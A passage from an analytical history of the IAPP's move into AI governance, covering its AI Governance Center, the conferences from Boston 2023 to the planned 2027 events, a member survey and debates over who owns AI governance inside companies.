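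The IAPP does not seem to have answered the conflict-of-interest concern directly. The closest it has come to a reply is its usual description of itself as a policy-neutral not-for-profit.

The October essay fits awkwardly with that. Hughes argued that lawmakers should recognise the profession, which is probably the policy that would bring the IAPP the most customers, though he did not argue for a stricter or looser AI law. As a not-for-profit, the IAPP has no shareholders to pay, but it still has to cover the salaries of almost 300 employees. This does not show that Hughes was wrong about the shortage, but it is a good reason to want evidence from someone who does not sell the training. In 2023 he relied mainly on the IAPP's own research.

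### Ashley Casovan's appointment

On 12 October, three weeks before the conference, the IAPP (2023) named Ashley Casovan the first managing director of the AI Governance Center. The IAPP had announced the conference five months earlier and closed its call for speakers in June. Casovan therefore had no part, as managing director, in the decision to hold it, and could have had only limited influence on the first programme.

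Casovan's job was largely public. She would be the IAPP's main voice on AI governance, guide the centre's content, and deal with industry leaders, policymakers, regulators and international organisations. The IAPP did not mention the conference when it described her duties.

Casovan had worked on open government, data governance and standards in city and federal government. As director of data and digital for the government of Canada, she led the development of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the IAPP called the world's first national government policy for responsible AI. The directive took effect in 2019 and covers federal departments that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them.

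Before a department puts such a system into use, it has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people it could affect, how reversible the effects would be, and the safeguards in place. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four levels, and the department has to publish the result. Software may decide on its own at the two lower levels, but a person has to make the final decision at the two higher ones. Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for expert review and for explaining decisions.

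If a department used software like the lender's to decide who got a government loan, its score would determine whether an official had to make the final decision. The manager who approves the lender's privacy assessment has much more freedom to choose the safeguards. Swift reported that Casovan had learned from her work on the policy how important human oversight of these systems was.

She later became executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from AI systems and already had a seat on the centre's advisory board. She also belonged to expert groups on AI at the OECD and the World Economic Forum. Casovan had spent much of her career on AI policy, so her appointment partly addressed Tene's worry about privacy people supervising AI governance.

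## The first conference in Boston and what followed, November 2023 to December 2026

Less than three weeks after naming Casovan, the IAPP opened AI Governance Global at the Omni hotel in Boston's Seaport district. Training began on 31 October 2023, and the main sessions ran on 2 and 3 November. They sold out, according to the IAPP's registration form. Marathe (2023) reported in *In Case You Missed It* that the conference "maxed out at 1,200 attendees". Transcend's *The future of AI governance* (2023), a post from a company that had a speaker there, put the number at nearly 1,200.

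The top ticket price on the form was $1,495. If all 1,200 people had paid that, the IAPP would have taken in about $1.8 million, roughly a tenth of what it earned from events in 2022. It probably took in less, because the form offered cheaper tickets to officials, academics and guests, though the IAPP also charged separately for training. The first conference therefore brought in decent revenue but made up a fairly small part of the IAPP's income.

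It also showed that enough people would come to a separate event at such short notice, which had been one doubt about the May plan. We don't know how many attendees would have been just as happy with extra AI sessions at the privacy summit. Marathe wrote that many were lawyers, technologists and technology policy advisers for various countries. Attracting technologists was one practical argument for putting AI in the name, and some did come, but the IAPP does not seem to have published a breakdown of attendees by job.

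Panels discussed how far the GDPR could accommodate AI. They also covered algorithmic disgorgement, in which the US Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete a model that it built by breaking the law. A university research group had two panels accepted, including one on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend (*AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2* is the group's own notice). A venture capitalist moderated a panel with Transcend's speaker and the chief executives of Credo AI and Arthur, which, like Transcend, sell software for overseeing AI.

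Advocacy groups and academics had a panel at 3:15 on the last afternoon. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* lists speakers from the Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Oxford and Brown, and advertises lessons from fields such as housing. This may have been the most useful session for someone from a mortgage lender, since discrimination was the part of the job that privacy staff knew least about.

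### The officials' case for auditors

The IAPP had decided in May to hold the conference in November, and it happened to fall in an eventful week for AI policy. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on Monday, the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI, and the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on Wednesday and Thursday.

Two American officials in Boston talked about the staff that all this would require. Russell Hanser worked at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, which had asked the public that spring how to hold AI systems to account. It received more than 1,400 comments. According to the IAPP's report from the conference, Hanser drew three main points from them:

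1. People outside a company need more information about its AI systems, in a form that lets them compare one system with another.
2. Somebody independent has to evaluate some systems, even where this goes against the company's interests.
3. There must be consequences when a system does not work as its maker says it does, either from customers who leave or from the law.

All three depend on people who can do the checking. Hanser said there was a significant need for auditors with the right training, resources and computing power, and that "we're going to need government investment here". He called the jobs "highly nascent". Nik Marda, chief of staff of the technology division in the White House's science and technology office, agreed that a new workforce was crucial and expected it to include company staff, outside auditors and regulators. He said the executive order would help by funding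 education through the National Science Foundation and making it easier to bring in talent from abroad.

This was good support for Hughes's claim of a shortage, and it came from people who did not sell courses. But Hanser was describing a different job from the one the IAPP was training people for. His auditor would come from outside the lender, with enough access and computing power to test the scoring model on thousands of past applications, and might reach a conclusion the lender disliked. Someone with the IAPP's certificate could prepare the paperwork for that visit and understand the auditor's report, but would not be qualified to do the audit, because the exam requires only familiarity with bias testing.

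In the IAPP's account, neither official proposed that a professional association train these people or that the law require a credential. They looked mainly to government, but that was not very secure either, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A third official on the panel, Vinhcent Le, gave the founders better support. Le, a board member of California's privacy regulator, said that a federal framework for managing AI risk had been "very instrumental" in shaping the agency's requirements for risk assessments. If privacy regulators were borrowing from AI frameworks, privacy officers would have to learn about those frameworks even if their employers didn't put them in charge of AI.

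### Who owned AI governance?

For readers who had missed the conference, *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* summarised how companies were organising their AI governance work. Castic and Ruehr, who wrote it, were partners at Hintze Law, which specialises in privacy.

Castic and Ruehr found that privacy teams played an important part because they knew how to assess risks and already had procedures a company could adapt. However, privacy teams were "not necessarily owning AI governance". At many companies the business side was taking sole or joint ownership of it, especially where AI was important to the company's products. They also named nine other groups with a role: security, legal, HR, procurement, data science, technology, product, compliance and risk.

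A typical programme had some or all of five parts: a committee drawn from several departments, principles and policies, impact assessments, fairness testing, and training. At the lender, the head of lending might own the scoring system, the committee might decide how large a gap in approval rates to tolerate, and the privacy officer might run the assessment and sit on the committee. The privacy officer needs some training for this, as do most of the other committee members.

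Castic and Ruehr gave no figures, so their account is the impression of two people at one conference. Any bias was probably toward overstating privacy leaders' role in AI, because they were privacy lawyers writing for the IAPP's website about an IAPP event, where companies with active privacy teams were likely to be well represented. Their account therefore counts against Hughes's statement in May that privacy leaders were being given responsibility for AI governance in over half of cases, at least if responsibility means ownership.

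They also suggested why a privacy office might not want sole ownership of AI governance. Many companies were struggling to find money and staff for it, especially when they treated it purely as compliance. Some did better by working with the business side to show what AI could do for the company as well as what could go wrong.

Castic and Ruehr agreed with Hughes about skills. They told privacy professionals that they already had many of the key ones, and could identify an AI system's risks, choose mitigations, define what fair operation meant, test before launch and monitor afterwards. The procedure is sensible, but Castic and Ruehr passed quickly over defining fairness and testing for it, the hard steps for which the lender's privacy officer would need the analyst. They listed companies' internal processes and outside tools for fairness testing, but didn't say how well these worked.

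They also urged companies to compare their approaches with those of their peers, as Hughes had in May.

### The IAPP-EY survey

The IAPP and EY, the accounting and consulting firm, ran a survey of 43 questions about governing privacy and AI, which the IAPP sent to its members around the world. *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, by LaLonde and Kanthasamy, reports more than 500 responses from over 50 countries. The IAPP published the privacy results in November 2023 and the AI results on 5 December.

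The survey's main finding was that 60% of respondents worked for organisations that had an AI governance function or would probably have one within a year. The survey went only to IAPP members, and fewer than 1% of them replied, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. In its press release, the IAPP reported the 60% result as "60% of organizations", a broader claim than the survey supports.

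The survey ran for five weeks and finished in July, so it cannot have opened before late May. By then the IAPP had already launched the AI Governance Center, so the results cannot have influenced that decision. Hughes and Niva had also written to these same members that many of them were already governing AI, and their letter may have influenced some of the answers.

The survey is more informative about what was going wrong. Respondents named these obstacles to running an AI governance programme:

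| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No control over how the organisation deploys AI | 57% |
| The organisation does not fully understand AI's benefits and risks | 56% |
| Pace of change in the technology | 45% |
| Pace of change in regulation | 42% |
| Lack of professional training and certification | 33% |
| Lack of qualified AI governance professionals | 31% |

LaLonde and Kanthasamy attribute the first four figures to respondents who already used AI but are less clear about the last two, so the comparison is somewhat rough. The most common complaint was about authority, and the least common were about the shortages that the IAPP had set out to fix. Suppose the lender's marketing department buys a tool that decides which customers see an offer for a cheap loan, and tells nobody. A certificate does not help the privacy officer, who finds out about the tool when a customer complains.

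Training could do more about the second obstacle, although executives and product managers may need it most. It would also help people keep up with some of the growth in regulation and technology. The survey therefore supports the IAPP's plan, but it more strongly supports giving somebody the power to stop a deployment.

Seventy-four percent of respondents said their organisations were using AI products or planned to within a year, mostly for data analysis and automating processes. Only 60% had a governance function in place or on the way, which implies that at least 14% expected to have AI but no dedicated function. Some of them may not have needed one if they used AI only for simple tasks such as sorting invoices.

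### A new mission and a shorter name

When it released the survey, the IAPP still described its purpose as helping to "define, promote and improve the privacy profession globally". On 23 September 2024, Hughes announced a new mission at P.S.R., in a session that the IAPP (2024) also broadcast. The association would now serve "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility". It also dropped its full name and kept the initials.

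In a press release that day, the IAPP (2024) said the changes reflected its broader membership and the growing needs of organisations facing overlapping and conflicting digital rules. It also opened a Cybersecurity Law Center and hired Jim Dempsey, a specialist in the field, to run it.

The new wording gave AI governance the same standing as privacy, at least on paper. In May 2023 the IAPP had treated it as something for privacy staff to learn, but by December it was calling it a domain of its own. The IAPP seems to have been happy with its AI centre, since only 16 months later it set up a cybersecurity centre that also offered research and resources under an outside expert. Neither change shows whether employers saw AI governance as a separate profession.

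### From Boston to Brussels, Dublin and Singapore

The second AI Governance Global took place in Brussels in June 2024, shortly after the EU approved its AI Act. The IAPP advertised it as "a new event", and over 600 people came, according to its recap. The speakers included Brad Smith of Microsoft, Nick Clegg of Meta and Dragoş Tudorache, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament. Much of the discussion was about whether the Act could become the standard for AI, as the GDPR had for privacy, the comparison Hughes had been making for a year.

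The conference does not seem to have had a North American edition in 2024. The IAPP says it "returned to Boston" in September 2025. By then the European edition had moved to Dublin. IAPP's *Take the lead on European AI Governance* (2025) advertised sessions there on AI literacy, standards and the governance of AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

| Date | Place | Format |
|---|---|---|
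| November 2023 | Boston | Separate conference |
| June 2024 | Brussels | Separate conference |
| 2025 | Dublin | Separate conference |
| July 2025 | Singapore | Combined with the Asia Privacy Forum |
| September 2025 | Boston | Separate conference |
| June 2026 | Dublin | Separate conference |
| October 2026 | Seattle | Combined with P.S.R. |
| April 2027 (planned) | London | Combined with the UK Intensive, a data protection conference |
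| September 2027 (planned) | Vancouver | Combined with P.S.R. |

The IAPP first combined its privacy and AI governance events in Singapore. It sold them as "2 events in 1", each with its own agenda, but their subjects overlapped. Five of the 12 sessions on the AI agenda had "privacy" in the title, including one about a day in the life of a privacy lawyer in Asia.

The Dublin conference of June 2026 was still separate. The European Commission's calendar listing, *IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2026*, gave its size as more than 700 professionals. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan (2026) wrote that attendees ranged from technicians and product owners to lawyers and regulators, and that speakers had moved on from the contents of the AI Act to how to comply with it.

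They had more time to do so than they had expected, because the EU had postponed some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Casovan reported that practitioners still found the new deadline tight. For the comparison with the GDPR, this puts a lender's main deadline more than four years after the first conference.

One of the Dublin panels also questioned how far a company should rely on specialists. Business units were buying AI tools on their own, often before anyone had set rules for them, and members surveyed in 2023 had made a similar complaint. The panellists wanted companies to spread AI governance expertise across departments instead of concentrating it in one compliance team. That could increase training sales, since more people would need training, but it differs from Hughes's model of a trained professional in a designated post.

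### Why did the IAPP combine the conferences?

The IAPP announced the North American merger after P.S.R. 2025. It said in *The 2026 call for speaking proposals is open* that P.S.R. would move to Seattle, share a venue with AI Governance Global and take both names. It did not say why, and does not seem to have published a reason since. It also did not explain why Europe kept a separate conference for another year.

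The difference between the two regions was temporary. EDPO's *IAPP UK Intensive 2026 in London* (2026), a data protection company's account of that conference, mentioned that the Dublin event would join the London one in a larger venue the next year. The IAPP has since confirmed this for April 2027. By mid-2026, after the Dublin conference, the IAPP's list of upcoming events included no separate AI Governance Global, and the Singapore event had become a single forum on privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law.

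The calls for speakers suggest that AI was becoming more prominent rather than being absorbed back into privacy. For Seattle, the IAPP suggested 12 topics, two of which mentioned AI. For IAPP P.S.R. + AI Governance Global in Vancouver, it suggested eight, and the first three were about AI. These were only suggestions, not a programme, and the IAPP may simply have rewritten the list.

Ivan Houlihan, who works for Ireland's inward investment agency, went to Seattle in October 2026. He wrote in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that the event had reinforced for him how closely questions about AI skills now connect with privacy and cybersecurity. He was particularly interested in software that gains an AI feature after a company has started using it. If a lender approved its customer-service software in 2023 and the supplier adds an AI agent in 2026, the old assessment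 may be of little use in judging whether the agent can change a customer's account. Checking this takes both the privacy officer's knowledge of data and contracts and the security team's knowledge of permissions, so it makes some sense for both to attend the same conference.

The IAPP's main summit also changed in the same direction. By 2026, privacy was no longer the only subject in its title, as MLex, a regulatory news service, noted. After the meeting in Washington that spring, Casovan (2026), in another of her *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote that AI governance "no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference". She reported that panels with practical examples and frameworks that people could take home had replaced introductory talks on the AI Act. Casovan runs the centre, so she had reason to see progress, but the new title and the sessions she described fit her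 account.

She also chaired a discussion there on whether banks and other financial institutions were building entirely new processes to govern AI or adding to their existing privacy, legal and risk frameworks. Lenders still faced that question three years after the launch.
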